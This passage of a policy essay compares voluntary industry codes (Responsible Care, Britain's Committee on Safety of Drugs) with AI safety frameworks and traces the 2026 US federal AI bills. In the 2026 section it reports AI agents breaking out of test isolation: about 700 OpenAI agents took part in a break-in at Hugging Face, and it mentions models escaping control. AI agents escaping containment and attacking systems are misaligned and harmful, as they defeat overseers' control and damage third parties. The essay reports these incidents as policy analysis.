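In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They tracked American plants' releases of 246 chemicals between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.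 They found no sign that the programme improved its members' performance, though it would be too strong to say that it made their performance worse.

King and Lenox explain how a weak code can protect the worst companies. If every company joins, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one, and after an accident a careless company can claim it followed accepted practice. Voluntary AI safety frameworks could have the same effect, because a legislator who sees that every developer has one may not notice how much they differ.

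The study did not test whether Responsible Care held off regulation, and the timing of later laws does not settle the question. In October 1990, about a year after the programme began, Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act that covered toxic emissions and chemical accidents. But under the main federal law on new chemicals, passed in 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical and could usually go ahead if the agency did nothing. Congress kept this basic design until 2016, when it required the agency to make a finding about each new chemical before production could begin.

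Here a power to block did turn into something like a licence, moving from level 4 to level 5 on the scale from promise to permission. The change took 40 years, and Congress made it by tightening its own earlier statute, which already contained the notice requirement. Responsible Care may have slowed the change or made no difference.

### British drug approval

British drug approval is a much better precedent for the critics, because a voluntary review there did become a compulsory licence. The review was set up because of thalidomide, a drug sold from 1957 to 1961 that harmed babies in the womb. In April 1963 the government announced that it would appoint an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs. The committee would advise whether a new drug's toxicity tests were adequate before a company tried it on patients, and whether its clinical trials were adequate before it went on general sale.

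*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) explains that the committee had no legal powers and depended on the industry's cooperation. The companies mostly cooperated. The health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told Parliament that five drugs had apparently gone on the market without clearance (Hansard, 1965). He put all five cases down to misunderstandings. The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on sale.

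Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968. From 1971, when it took effect, a company needed a certificate to test a new drug on people and a licence to sell it. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, calls the committee's earlier work a "voluntary licensing system", a phrase that makes the step to compulsory licensing look natural.

However, the government was already considering a law before the voluntary scheme existed. It announced (Hansard, 1963) that it was reviewing drug law "with a view to legislation", that this would take time, and that action on safety should not wait. Two members of the advisory group dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The scheme was therefore a stopgap, and thalidomide led to both the scheme and the law.

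The committee's success did not save it either. According to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, the government acknowledged that the voluntary system had the industry's full support but said that legal backing "should not be further delayed". A writer in The Spectator (1970) complained that the scheme had worked perfectly well and that Robinson replaced it only because he had attacked it from the start. If that is right, the scheme's good record could not change his mind about wanting a law.

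The closest AI equivalent to the British committee is the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models. In both, officials or experts outside the company examine a product before its release. A safety framework leaves that judgement to the company, so an agency gets less practice making decisions. A British government with a majority in Parliament can also pass a law far more easily than American legislators.

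### What changed in 2026?

Voluntary frameworks had existed since 2023, so they are a poor explanation for the tougher proposals of 2026. In the summer of 2025, Senate Republicans were still trying to stop states from regulating AI. By September 2026, Ted Cruz, who had helped lead that effort, was negotiating over a federal power to keep unsafe models off the market. Most of the big developers had frameworks at both times. Either something else must have changed, or legislators must have started to see the frameworks differently.

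The push for regulation followed a change in the models. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House began to consider vetting new models, and Anthropic itself asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Both happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so it can't have caused either.

The July attack probably mattered more in Congress. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, but METR's investigation found that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI. They wrote that recent incidents involving swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, Solender reported.

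But their bill dates from 2025 and they had proposed licences in 2023, so the break-in gave them a better argument for something they already wanted. Solender describes a similar revival of other proposals, including Representative Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. He links the revival to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI about a week earlier, so the break-in was not the only cause of the September activity.

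Public opinion is harder to assess. In polls from before the first framework, majorities already wanted a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance, but their support did not make Congress act. The attack and the employees' warnings probably made voters and politicians pay more attention, but may not have changed their minds. Solender notes that big bipartisan laws tend to follow crises, citing those Congress passed after the Covid pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

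In terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, the crisis made it easier to campaign for a law, and the companies' voluntary restraint was no longer enough to deter one. But campaigning was still difficult. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

If the frameworks influenced the decision to legislate, they most likely did so by disappointing people. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", and on November 19, 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules. By then Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's safeguards had failed to contain its agents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) was the first comprehensive check of the promises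 the companies had made to the White House two years earlier.

This counts against the frameworks only if legislators would have trusted the companies more without them. That seems unlikely for people like Hawley and Blumenthal, who wanted a law from the start. It is more plausible for legislators who were willing to give self-regulation a chance and then watched it fail. The frameworks may have delayed these legislators' demand for a law in 2024 and 2025 and strengthened it in 2026.

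### The content of a law and the decision to pass one

In the recombinant DNA and British drug cases, a voluntary scheme influenced the content of legislation more than whether it passed. The main federal measures of 2026 show that in AI, too, what prompts a measure is often not where its text comes from.

| Measure | What seems to have prompted it | Where its main rules came from |
|---|---|---|
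| White House order of June 2026 | Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks | A classified government benchmark |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, and the wish for one national rule in place of many state laws | Company frameworks, by way of the state laws |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Concerns that both senators had in 2023, made more urgent by rogue agents | Government testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that broke out of tests, and distrust of rules that companies write | Government standards, with company frameworks in a smaller role |
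| MONITOR Act | Agents that escaped control, and Congress's failure to regulate social media | Probably the administration's own reviews |

The frameworks may have contributed to two parts of the FRONTIER Act, its preemption of state law and the power it would give the government to stop dangerous models. Once three states had turned the frameworks into slightly different legal duties, companies and many Republicans had a stronger reason to want a federal law that would replace all three. Without the frameworks, there might have been less state law to preempt when the bill emerged in July, and its Republican sponsor might have had less reason to accept the power to stop models.

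This is a plausible route from a voluntary promise to a federal power, and the critics have mostly overlooked it. But the framework laws added to existing pressure for a national rule. Republicans tried to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025, before California had passed its framework law, and states were also regulating many other uses of AI.

A ready-made text can also make legislators more willing to act, because they have less to invent and can tell companies that the duties are familiar. In Karnofsky's experience, lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. This helps a disclosure law more than a licensing law, because no framework requires a company to wait for the government's permission. A legislator who wants that rule has to find it elsewhere and defend it as new.

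Some legislators want to build on voluntary practices. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already testing models informally and that he would like to "firm it up". Representative Lori Trahan said her FRONTIER Act should "just be the start", so critics have good reason to expect more demands if it passes. However, Hawley was talking about the government's own tests, and Trahan's hope does not show how a later Congress would vote.

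Johnson's position is similarly weak evidence that the frameworks hold off regulation. He said the companies could police themselves, as the deterrence theory would predict. But he argued against a moratorium on AI development on the grounds that America would lose its lead over China, and he could have made that argument even if no company had published a framework.
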